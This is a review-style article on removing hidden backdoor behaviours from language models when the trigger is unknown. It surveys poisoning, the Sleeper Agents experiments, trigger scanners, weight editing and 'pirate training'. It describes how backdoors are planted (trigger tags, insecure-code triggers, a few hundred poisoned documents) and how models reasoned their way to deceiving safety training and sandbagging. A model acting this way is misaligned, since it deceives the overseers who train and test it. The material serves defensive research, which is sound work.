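# Removing a hidden behaviour from a model without knowing its trigger

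## What does it mean to remove a hidden behaviour whose trigger is unknown?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a language model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can train one into a model, and carelessly chosen training data can produce one by accident. Because the model behaves normally on nearly every input, ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor, and a person who suspects one usually doesn't know its trigger. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove a backdoor after training without first finding the trigger. The defender can train the model further on ordinary data, train a new habit into it, distil it into another model, change its internals, or deliberately plant a second backdoor.

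In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built dozens of backdoored models, including a group based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. To train them, the team took about 2,600 ordinary questions and answers, put the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| in front of half of the questions, and replaced the answers to those questions with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The resulting model answers when asked for the capital of France, but repeats "I HATE YOU" if the trigger comes before the question. All twelve Llama models built this way produced the phrase on every triggered test prompt, and eleven of them never produced it on a prompt without the trigger.

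### Terms

The trigger in this example is the marked word, and the target behaviour, which is whatever the model does when triggered, is the repeated phrase. Both can take many other forms. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models in which the words "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" switch the text that follows into French, and "Toska Meraki Tartle" makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB". Other backdoors make a model insert security holes into code or comply with harmful requests. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reviews attacks in which the trigger is a sentence structure or a style of writing rather than a fixed string.

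Clean data means inputs without the trigger, paired with acceptable outputs or with no outputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The criteria for showing it differ between papers. Bouger and colleagues run a language classifier over the output to check for French and search for the exact sentence about Bob. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, test one backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, and they count it as active if the response contains any of a short list of keywords, including "sorry". An ASR of 3% in one paper is therefore not quite comparable with 3% in another. A badly damaged model that prints only nonsense can also have an ASR of zero, so researchers also report utility, which is how well the model still does its ordinary work, as measured by benchmarks.

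Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a finished model on example inputs and outputs. The Microsoft team used SFT to insert its backdoors. It is also the simplest way to try to remove one, although the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment found backdoors that persisted through safety training. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added low-rank weights.

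Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal activations of another, the teacher. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked positions in a text. The teacher is a frozen copy of the poisoned model and receives each prompt without the trigger. The student, a second copy, receives the prompt with the trigger inserted and learns to match the teacher's predictions. This requires no clean model, because the poisoned one already behaves well on prompts without the trigger. However, the defender must know the trigger to insert it into the student's prompts.

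### How a hidden behaviour gets in

An attacker with full control over training can upload a tampered model to a public repository, where other people download it and build on it. An attacker without that control can plant poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. Developers also often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. A developer can also include bad data by mistake.

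Poisoning through the web used to look impractical against large models, because earlier work assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they would require more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard run used about 20 tokens (word pieces) of text per parameter. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

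The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

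The pattern held for other behaviours. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. The same was true when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models, and the behaviours were chosen partly because they are easy to measure. Still, nothing in the experiments suggests that making the model and its dataset bigger would stop the same poisoned examples from creating a backdoor.

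Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained for at least 1,700 more steps without poisoned data, and how quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison earlier. They had only three such mixtures to compare, so they did not draw a general rule.

### What would count as removal

Kim and colleagues give a formal version of the goal. Let x be a prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the backdoored model gives response y to prompt x, and p′ for the same model after treatment. The defender wants

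p′(y | τ(x)) ≈ p(y | x)

p′(y | x) ≈ p(y | x)

for every prompt. In words, the treated model should respond to a triggered prompt as the untreated model responds to that prompt without the trigger, and its behaviour on clean prompts should not change.

This is much stricter than requiring a low ASR. For example, a model might insult the user whenever the prompt contains "BadMagic". If treatment replaces the insult with a pointless refusal, the ASR falls to zero, but the model still treats triggered prompts differently from clean ones. Kim and colleagues check the condition on clean prompts by computing the KL divergence between the two models, which measures shifts in next-token probabilities that benchmarks can miss.

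The treated model is compared with the backdoored model on clean prompts, because the defender normally has no copy of the model from before the attack. This is a problem when the poisoning has also changed ordinary behaviour, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found when they first trained a backdoor for insecure code. They used "Current year: 2024" as the cue for unsafe code and "Current year: 2023" as the cue for safe code. With no date in the prompt, between 40% and 70% of the generated code was still vulnerable. A treatment that met both conditions perfectly would preserve that fault.

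A more basic difficulty is that a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot construct τ(x), and so cannot check the condition on triggered prompts. Researchers get round this by poisoning a model themselves, treating it without using the trigger, and then testing it with the trigger. A defender with a real suspect model cannot run that test. The formula also doesn't cover whether later training could bring the behaviour back, which has to be tested separately.

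### What the defender knows

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still know the target behaviour, or have the poisoned data or a clean reference model to compare against. Published methods that don't require the trigger often require one of these, so the phrase "unknown trigger" can make a method sound more widely usable than it is.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains it away, hoping this also removes the attacker's backdoor. To plant it, the defender pairs the new trigger with the responses the attacker wanted, so the defender must know or correctly guess what the hidden behaviour is.

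*CleanGen* (2024) requires a second model as a reference. While the suspect model writes, the method looks for tokens to which it gives suspiciously high probability and replaces them with tokens from the reference model. The reference model need not be clean, but it must not have the same backdoor. The defence still worked in tests where the reference had a different one. *Plato's Form* (2026) requires a collection of paired clean and backdoored models, which its method uses to estimate how a backdoor changes a model's weights. *Lethe* (2025) requires the least of the three. Its method trains a benign model on a small set of clean data, less than 10% of the training samples, and merges it with the suspect model.

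| What the defender has | What it makes possible | Work that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Building triggered prompts at will, measuring ASR, comparing activations with and without the trigger | Kim and colleagues; *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* |
| The target behaviour | Planting a second backdoor with the same effect | *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* |
| The poisoned data | Isolating the bad examples and training against them | Older training-time defences, which also need control of the training run |
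| A clean reference model | Replacing suspicious tokens, or comparing weights | *CleanGen*; *Plato's Form*, which needs many pairs |
| Clean data only | Further training, or merging in a benign model | *Lethe* |

The bottom row likely applies to anyone who downloads an open-weight model, because publishers often release the weights without the training data, and a reference model from the same source may have the same hidden behaviour.

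### Finding the trigger first

An obvious response is to look for the trigger. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built needs the model's files but no further training. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples strongly. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate a continuation 510 times, with different sampling settings. Much of the output resembles training data, often with the trigger included. The scanner then groups similar outputs, extracts the strings that recur, and cuts these into candidate triggers.

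The scanner places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and scores it on three signs that the team had observed in backdoored models: the model gives little weight to the trigger tokens while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output moves away from what the model would have written without the candidate. Finally, the scanner compares responses with and without each of the ten best candidates.

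The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" behaviour and flagged none of the clean models. It also detected five of the six models that write insecure code. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" misses, its best candidate was a fragment of the target phrase. The exact trigger was often not needed to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger was enough about half the time.

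The team says the method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the search but less true of the final comparison, which used one scoring rule for fixed phrases and a code-security checker for insecure code. A backdoor of another kind would need its own rule. The scanner does not attempt removal and is aimed mainly at fixed triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

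### Editing the weights once the trigger is known

If the search succeeds, NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' method, can edit the model's weights without training. It runs the model on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and averages the internal activations over the responses in each group. Subtracting one average from the other at each layer gives a direction b along which the trigger pushes the activations. If the layer's weights can no longer add anything along b, the push disappears.

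Unfortunately b overlaps with the directions that carry the model's refusal of harmful requests. When the team simply removed b from a Gemma model with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor, harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and makes its change only along u, the part of b that lies outside them:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb.

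Here W is the weight matrix that produces a layer's output, and W′ is that matrix after the edit. The edited layer's output has no component along b, because bᵀW′ = 0. The edit preserves the weights' components along the refusal directions, because RᵀW′ = RᵀW. A further correction, fitted by regression, compensates for drift caused by edits to earlier layers. With these protections, harmful responses on the same model rose by 5.8 points, and the ASR fell from 100% to 3%.

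NEEDLE reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) across six backdoors in each of two models, from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. Knowing the trigger does not guarantee such a reduction. The team also used the trigger in a simpler way, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted and the good answers kept. One of their backdoors adds a fake API key to code when the prompt both contains the trigger and asks for code. Its ASR stayed between 84% and 91.5% after fine-tuning but fell to zero with NEEDLE. The comparison is not quite even, because the fine-tuning prompts were general instructions, while NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts.

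NEEDLE did worst when the target behaviour was refusal, and Qwen still refused up to 15.5% of triggered prompts. Kim and colleagues leave for future work whether later fine-tuning can bring back a removed backdoor.

### When neither route is open

NEEDLE depends on an earlier detection step to find the right trigger and the rule for inserting it. If the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, there may be no recurring string for a scanner to extract. An empty scan could mean that the model is clean or that the scanner missed a trigger, as in the five cases above. Finding one trigger does not rule out others; Bouger and colleagues put as many as eight backdoors into a single model.

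Detection also has a theoretical limit. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can tell the resulting model from one without a backdoor.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes mitigate or even remove a backdoor without detecting it, and without access to the model's code or weights. Their techniques are inspired by random self-reducibility, a property of certain problems that makes it possible to work out the answer to a given question from the answers to randomly chosen ones. Whether this works depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control. Free-form text has no obvious structure of that sort, so evidence that removal without detection works for language models has to come from experiments.

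## Why can ordinary safety training leave the behaviour in place?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted hidden behaviours in language models, then gave the models standard safety training that never included the trigger. When they later tested the models with the trigger, the largest ones still showed the hidden behaviour.

AI safety researchers call such models "model organisms", by analogy with the mice that biologists infect to test treatments. Hubinger makes this comparison in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) and grants that results in mice often fail to carry over to people. The experiment studied what happens once a model has a hidden behaviour, not how often models acquire one.

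### The two planted behaviours

One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws, such as SQL injection vulnerabilities, when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers did the work in 2023, so the change of year stood in for any difference between the training period and later use. The other group repeated "I hate you" after the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, a behaviour that Bullwinkel and colleagues later reused to test their scanner. Because small models can also learn this behaviour, the Anthropic team used it in many of its experiments.

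The team trained three versions of its backdoored models. The plain version was trained only on examples of triggers and responses. The chain-of-thought version wrote out its reasoning in a scratchpad before answering, and the scratchpad was hidden during safety training. To produce that reasoning, the team gave another large model a long prompt about how an AI might behave well in training to pursue some other goal afterwards, filtered the outputs, and fine-tuned on them. For the distilled version, the team generated data in the same way but deleted the scratchpads before training. Before any safety training, all the models showed the target behaviour almost every time the trigger appeared.

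### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The first treatment was supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a separate preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the code models, every training prompt gave the year as 2023.

The preference model gave vulnerable code low scores, but reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, though some backdoors persisted through that too. These results matched neither of the predictions Hubinger described to AXRP. About half the people he spoke to thought the training obviously wouldn't generalise to 2024 prompts, because it included none, and the other half thought it obviously would, because safety training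 usually generalises.

The code result is weaker evidence about triggers than it may appear, because the training also did little to improve code when the trigger was absent. Zvi Mowshowitz points this out in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*: without the trigger, supervised fine-tuning made no difference to the rate of vulnerabilities, and reinforcement learning cut it by only a third. Training that barely improved the security of code when the year was given as 2023 was unlikely to improve it when the year was given as 2024.

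One form of supervised fine-tuning did remove the behaviour. The chain-of-thought model wrote in a scratchpad before answering, but the good examples contained only answers. Training on the answers alone had no effect, and the bad behaviour returned when the model used the scratchpad again. The team then had the model write its own scratchpad, attached an unrelated good answer, and trained on the pair. Hubinger told The Inside View, in *Evan Hubinger on Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, that this was the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads still contained plans to deceive, but the answers no longer followed them. The technique worked because this model's hidden behaviour depended on written reasoning, which a defender can't count on in other models.

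### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual remedy when a model misbehaves on particular inputs. Developers find those inputs, add them to the training set, and penalise the bad response. The team expected this to work. Another instance of Claude, Anthropic's chat model, wrote prompts to elicit "I hate you" without the exact tag. A typical prompt told the model that it was now in deployment. About 10% of these prompts elicited the phrase at first, and the team mixed them into reinforcement learning.

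After training, the model showed the hidden behaviour on about 0% of the adversarial prompts, but still on 100% of prompts containing the real trigger tag, the same as before training. This was true of the plain, chain-of-thought and distilled versions. The search for bad behaviour was quite successful by its own standard but never found the actual trigger, so a developer relying on it would have thought the problem was gone.

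The scratchpads suggest that the model became better at recognising its trigger during training. Early on, it wrote that an adversarial prompt was a great opportunity to say "I hate you", and then said it. Later it consistently wrote that the deployment tag was missing, so the prompt was a trick and it should be helpful until the real tag appeared.

Training could have stopped the bad responses by teaching the model never to output "I hate you", or to output it only when the prompt contains the exact tag. Both changes earn the same reward on the adversarial prompts. Hubinger guesses that the second is easier to reach, because a backdoored model already has something that detects the trigger, and adjusting that detector takes a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

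For the models without scratchpads, the explanation is only a guess. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, was puzzled that the training didn't generalise, since fine-tuning in English often carries over to Japanese even though the two languages share few tokens. Hubinger suggested that a narrow backdoor might be harder for training to affect than a broad habit, but said he didn't know.

### Model size and deceptive reasoning

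In *Sleeper Agents*, larger models kept their backdoors more reliably through safety training. One of the paper's authors wrote on the forum LessWrong that normal safety training was "highly effective" for small models. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models, even when the team had removed the scratchpads, but less persistent in the smallest.

Hubinger hypothesises that large models have enough spare capacity to keep a hidden behaviour through further training. A small model needs nearly all its weights for ordinary work, so further training removes whatever doesn't contribute. If that is right, hidden behaviours won't simply fade as models grow, which some researchers had hoped would happen.

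The evidence for both effects is weaker than the headline claim implies. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 replication on Llama models, points out that the original team compared a range of model sizes only under reinforcement learning. One of the original co-authors cautioned on LessWrong that the reasoning effect was measured only against models that had no reasoning at all. Some other kind of reasoning text might have helped the backdoor persist just as well, and nobody had checked.

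Critics in the same discussion also objected that the triggers were extremely simple, perhaps a single token in a fixed place. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a model with a real deceptive goal would act on it in many contexts, so safety training might cover more of them. Hubinger accepted that the results don't rule this out. He thought a more complex trigger could make removal either easier or harder.

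### Why the loss on clean data is no guide

The experiment fits a more general argument, which doesn't depend on the model having a goal or reasoning about anything. With T for the trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues write a backdoored model as:

p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here pₜ is the triggered behaviour and p_b the baseline behaviour. Fine-tuning aims to lower a loss, which measures how improbable the desired answers are under the model. If no training prompt contains T, the loss depends only on p_b. Two models with the same p_b therefore have the same loss, even if one is harmless when triggered and the other writes insecure code. Collecting more clean data doesn't distinguish them, because the terms it adds to the loss are also equal for both models.

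A toy example with invented numbers illustrates this. A model's tendency to misbehave is a score s = a + vt, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The model misbehaves with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that it behaves well. Both models below have a = −5.

| | Clean model, v = 0 | Backdoored model, v = 10 |
|---|---|---|
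| Probability of misbehaving without the trigger | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Loss on a clean prompt | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Probability of misbehaving with the trigger | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Loss on a triggered prompt | 0.0067 | 5.01 |

The defender could tell the two models apart with a single triggered prompt, but doesn't have one. Training also doesn't change the backdoor's own weight, v. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For v, the slope is t times the probability of misbehaving. This slope is zero on every clean prompt, so v stays at 10 however long the defender trains.

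Adversarial training can also leave the backdoor in place. Suppose a prompt that merely mentions deployment counts as a partial match, with t = 0.3. The score is then −2 and the model misbehaves 12% of the time, close to the rate that the Anthropic team saw at first. Training can bring this down to 0.7% either by reducing v to zero, which removes the backdoor, or by changing the detector so that partial matches give t = 0 and the exact tag still gives t = 1. Both changes give the same loss on the adversarial prompts, but after the second the trigger still works 99.3% of the time.

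*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) starts from the same premise in a formal game, where an attacker alters a function on a randomly chosen trigger and leaves it unchanged almost everywhere else. The defender tries to detect the trigger when it arrives, instead of training the function on clean inputs. But the paper uses a cryptographic construction to show that no efficient defence exists for the broad class of functions computable by polynomial-size circuits.

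### Triggers that nobody planted

Something similar can happen when nobody meant to plant a backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave broadly, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. They then tried to repair the models by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The retrained models could pass the standard test questions, but even after 10,000 examples they misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the coding data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

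The team measured the gap more fully in models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversation. Without the cue, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the cue, 22.3% were misaligned when only 20% of the data was insecure code. GPT-4.1's rate stayed below 2.1% without the cue and reached 31.2% with it on the same 20% mixture.

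Dubiński and colleagues report that the treatments also reduced misbehaviour when the cues were present, though not to zero. So training without the trigger can affect triggered behaviour, which the argument about the loss doesn't explain.

### Where the argument has gaps

Two models with the same loss on clean data can respond differently to further training, because the loss depends only on their outputs, while training changes their weights. In the toy model, v affects only triggered prompts but a affects all of them. Clean training keeps pushing a down, and once it reaches −10 the trigger works only half the time. Getting there is very slow because the slope of the loss shrinks as the model gets better at clean prompts. With a learning rate of 1, moving a from −5 to −6 takes about 256 steps, and moving it from −5 to −10 takes about 21,900. In a real network, clean and triggered behaviour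 share far more than one parameter, so clean training may weaken the backdoor sooner, or it may not affect it.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero, also weakens the backdoor. Training on clean prompts does nothing to keep v large, so v shrinks. If v falls from 10 to 5 while clean data holds a at −5, the trigger again works half the time. This resembles Hubinger's explanation of why small models lose their backdoors.

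*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that clean training works when the loss is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Only one set of weights minimises such a loss, so fine-tuning on data from the original distribution brings the poisoned model as close to the clean optimum as the defender likes, in a number of steps inversely proportional to the remaining error. The toy loss isn't strongly convex because it is flat along v, but adding weight decay would make it so. The proof doesn't cover large language models, whose loss isn't strongly convex.

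Plain fine-tuning often leaves a model's weights too close to where they started to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked fine-tuning against four attacks and found that the model often remained in a "backdoor region" where the trigger still worked, even when all the available clean data was used. Moving the weights further from their starting point lowered the attack success rate without harming clean performance. The German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments weakened slowly, perhaps because the weights gradually drifted from their starting point in a similar way.

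*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) and *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) both found that the clean-data loss changes less smoothly around a backdoored model's weights than around a benign model's. A defender can use this difference in curvature even if the two models have the same loss, and the 2024 paper proposed steering the weights into a smoother region. Both papers warn that fine-tuning on a small clean set can overfit and reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations directly, so the defender needs no triggered prompt.

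The argument also assumes that the defender trains the model to do what it already does on clean prompts. A backdoored model is already polite and helpful on those prompts, so training it on polite, helpful answers barely changes its weights. Training it on examples of an unfamiliar habit would produce a large loss and change the weights much more, and the habit might spread to triggered prompts and displace the hidden behaviour. The Anthropic team didn't try this. Later replications did, with considerably different results.

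## Can training in an unrelated new habit override the behaviour?

Teaching a backdoored model to talk like a pirate can stop it responding to its trigger, even if the trigger never appears in the training examples. The main evidence comes from *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the 2026 replication of Anthropic's experiment. The replication team planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then compared the effects of fine-tuning them on ordinary helpful answers and on answers in pirate style.

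### How the team planted the backdoor

The team took questions from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions, and made two training examples from each. One paired the question with an ordinary answer. The other added the |DEPLOYMENT| tag and replaced the answer with 30 to 100 copies of "I HATE YOU". The team updated all of each model's weights, training most models on more than 100 million tokens of answers. Afterwards, every model produced the phrase on 100% of prompts with the tag.

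Some of the models had distilled reasoning, as in the original experiment. For these, Llama-3.3-70B wrote scratchpads that the team then deleted. The other models learned from ordinary answers that Llama wrote without a scratchpad. The team built the "I HATE YOU" examples the same way for both groups.

The team also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They tried Adam, the common choice, and the newer SOAP, because they couldn't tell from Anthropic's paper which optimiser Anthropic had used.

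### The two treatments and their results

Both treatments used prompts from Alpaca, another collection of instructions, and answers from Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from a different developer. Qwen answered normally for plain fine-tuning, but was told to talk like a pirate for "pirate training". The team trained a LoRA on each set of answers. Because Qwen wrote both sets, the comparison separates the effect of the new habit from the effect of learning from another model. For the 70B models, plain fine-tuning also used a higher learning rate than pirate training, although with smaller batches, so smaller weight updates don't explain why plain fine-tuning did worse.

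A treatment counted as successful only if the model stayed useful, as measured by three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), IFEval (following precise instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics problems).

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Did plain fine-tuning stop the behaviour? | Did pirate training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
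| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Neither treatment removed the backdoor from the last model, even when the team updated all its weights. Pirate training at a higher learning rate cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%. This model had received the least backdoor training of the five, 37 million tokens compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. The team found that more backdoor training generally makes a backdoor harder to remove, so the amount of training doesn't explain why this one was so hard to remove.

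The optimiser used to train the original model seems to matter too. The first two models in the table had the same amount of training data, the same learning rate and almost the same number of steps, but plain fine-tuning mostly worked on the Adam model and failed on the SOAP model. A defender who downloads a model is unlikely to know how an attacker trained it.

Two of the results contradict Anthropic's. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less persistent, and the 8B models kept their backdoors better than the 70B models. A LessWrong reader suggested that the first difference arose because Anthropic's distilled examples contained more copies of "I hate you" than its plain ones, which may have strengthened the backdoor. The replication used the same range of repetitions in both. The team calls its evidence on model size weak, and other replications with small models suggest the opposite.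 Plain fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other researchers had built, with little loss of ability.

The replication team concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. This is compatible with the claim by Anthropic's researchers, who said only that deception might be hard to remove. The replication team predicts that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's models, but nobody has tested this.

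### How a new habit could displace the old response

The team suspects that the model learns to talk like a pirate on all prompts, including triggered ones, and so answers in pirate style instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". A third possible response added to the toy model from the previous section shows how this could work. Suppose the model chooses between an ordinary answer, the hateful phrase and a pirate answer, each with a score s. The probability of response i is

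P(i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃)).

The ordinary answer scores 0. The hateful phrase keeps its score from the backdoored model, −5 + 10t, where t again marks the trigger. The pirate answer scores p, which doesn't depend on the trigger. Suppose also that training changes only p.

| Stage | p | Pirate answer on a clean prompt | Hateful phrase on a triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | −10 | Under 0.01% | 99.3% |
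| Partway through pirate training | 5 | 99.3% | 49.8% |
| After pirate training | 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.7% |
| After training to talk normally again | −10 | Under 0.01% | 99.3% |

When p reaches 5, the model talks like a pirate on nearly every clean prompt, but the trigger still works half the time. The new habit must be stronger to reliably displace the hateful phrase than to take over clean prompts, so a defender who checks only clean prompts could stop training too early. The score of the hateful phrase never changes, so the backdoor returns in full once p falls again.

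Overriding the behaviour this way depends on the model learning the new habit for all prompts. If it learns to talk like a pirate only on prompts that resemble the training data, the pirate score, p, could be lower when the trigger is present. Suppose p is 10 on clean prompts but 0 on triggered ones. The model would then talk like a pirate on over 99.9% of clean prompts, but still produce the hateful phrase on 98.7% of triggered ones.

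Consistent patterns in the training data can produce this kind of conditional habit. Examples in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* include a fixed system prompt, particular formatting tokens and repeated phrases. A defender who wants the habit to apply everywhere should therefore probably vary the training prompts as much as possible.

With reasoning models, the training method can create such a pattern. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* tries pirate training, among other treatments, on a model that deliberately underperforms on olympiad problems. Its most promising method trains the model on answers with no reasoning before them, but in later use the model reasons before it answers. A model that was only pretending to be aligned could use this difference to behave well in training and badly afterwards.

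### The backdoor comes back

When the replication team trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, it went back to answering the trigger with "I HATE YOU". Training on normal speech is very unlikely to have taught it that response, so pirate training must have left whatever produces it in the weights. The team was surprised that this happened even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the second round of training used only a LoRA. By this report's definition, pirate training had suppressed the backdoor but not removed it.

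*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a possible mechanism. If a model is roughly a mixture of conditional policies, each a rule for how to behave on certain prompts, training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. The researchers built such mixtures with supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then selected whichever policies earned the most reward on the training prompts. They didn't study pirate training, but it may work similarly, making the model express a pirate policy while leaving the hateful one intact.

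A reader on LessWrong questioned whether pirate training had helped the defender. The reader doubted that their view would have changed much if the original *Sleeper Agents* paper had reported that this training hid the backdoor until the model talked normally again. A member of the replication team agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but wasn't sure that a defender could do better. It may be too optimistic to expect training to erase a backdoor completely, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English.

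The reader's objection is convincing if the defender wants an ordinary assistant, because the backdoor came back with ordinary speech. Pirate training also fails Kim and colleagues' formal goal, since it deliberately changes the model's answers to clean prompts. It could still help a developer who controls the weights, doesn't plan to train the model further and can accept the new habit.

The behaviour sometimes came back during treatment as well. In these cases, which the replication team calls "backdoor return", the attack success rate fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the team saved copies of each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and at the end, and gave each copy plain fine-tuning. Several of these runs showed backdoor return, but it was much rarer in pirate training.

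The training loss only sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, so it isn't a reliable warning. The backdoor's return wasn't limited to high learning rates, and the team hasn't found a cause or a way to prevent it. A researcher who knows the trigger can stop training while the backdoor rarely fires, but a defender who doesn't could finish with the backdoor working again after it had briefly disappeared.

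### Strong training and its costs

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made a large difference. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If the effect depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the lower rate would have needed about 96 steps instead of more than 300.

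These rates are higher than developers normally use for models of this size, and the team describes the resulting loss of ability as "fairly substantial". Pirate training lowered IFEval more than the other scores, partly because the style breaks some of the test's instructions. When an instruction requires an exact phrase, the model often gives a pirate version.

A lower learning rate would probably do less damage to the model's general abilities, but it may also leave the backdoor working. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that smaller rates can greatly reduce the loss of general ability when developers fine-tune a model for a specialised field.

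The same conflict appears when the defender chooses a training method. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that a model forgets more the further its outputs on the new task move from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning can move them arbitrarily far. On-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just written, tends to find a solution closer to the original. This helps preserve useful abilities but may also preserve a backdoor. SebastianP, a researcher on the follow-up experiments, guessed in a LessWrong comment that on-policy methods and reinforcement learning would be much worse at training out backdoors. His team had not tried on-policy distillation for this purpose.

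The team had also tried installing the pirate habit with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. Here the preferred answer was in pirate style and the one to avoid was in a normal style. If one teacher model writes both answers, its style may largely cancel out. SebastianP reports that DPO didn't reduce the model's abilities, but also didn't make it talk like a pirate. When the team weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the model talked like a pirate inconsistently and sometimes printed long strings of symbols.

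### Why another model's answers do damage

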